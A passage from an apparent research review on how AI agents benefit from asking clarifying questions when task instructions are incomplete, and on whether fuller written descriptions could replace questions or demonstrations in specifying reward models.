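Asking questions improves results when the user can supply the missing information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from multi-step tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete versions without the tool and 78% with it. It had solved all the complete versions, but the researchers had selected tasks that it could solve.

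Agents varied widely in how often they asked questions. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A note that the user was busy and should not be disturbed reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions from 186 to 124. Asking improved its partial progress by 23.3 percentage points without the note and 16.7 with it, so it kept most of the benefit while asking a third fewer questions. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out, because it often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption.

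Unstated conditions are harder to recover because nothing prompts the agent to ask about them. In their 2026 AM-Bench tests, Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. They estimated the benefit of answering by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average on the complete instruction. This raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points, from zero, when the constraints were missing. Since success on the complete instruction was 76.5%, the 3.2-point gain implies that agents asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

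Training can make agents more willing to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. These experiments all concern agents carrying out a task, and do not test whether a reward model's developer would get the same benefit from asking before training.

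### Whether a longer text would do the same job

When an author is aware of a condition and can state it, adding a sentence is simpler than recording demonstrations or answering questions. Clear instructions gave better masks than instructions rewritten by GPT-5, and AM-Bench agents did far better when given the full constraints than they were estimated to do by asking their own questions.

It is hard to know which sentences to add. Shah and colleagues observe that the things an agent should not do far outnumber the things it should. A writer who tried to list all the things it should not do would spend most of their effort on events that will never happen, and could still forget to mention the vase. A question or demonstration can direct the writer's attention to the few conditions that matter for the task. The resulting text may well be longer, as with GPT-5's rewritten commands and the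 instructions that Demo2Reward rewrote from demonstrations.

Longer descriptions also aren't necessarily precise. Some participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment tried to describe all their preferences, down to their second choice of airline, but their descriptions left unclear how they would trade one feature against another, such as how much more they would pay to avoid a stop. Their choices between actual flights gave more information about those trade-offs.

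A reward model must also apply every sentence of the text correctly, and the graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study often misapplied their criteria. Adding a condition to the text therefore helps only if the reward model checks it. The reward model needs another source of evidence for conditions the camera can't show, such as whether the soup was hot, however carefully they are worded.
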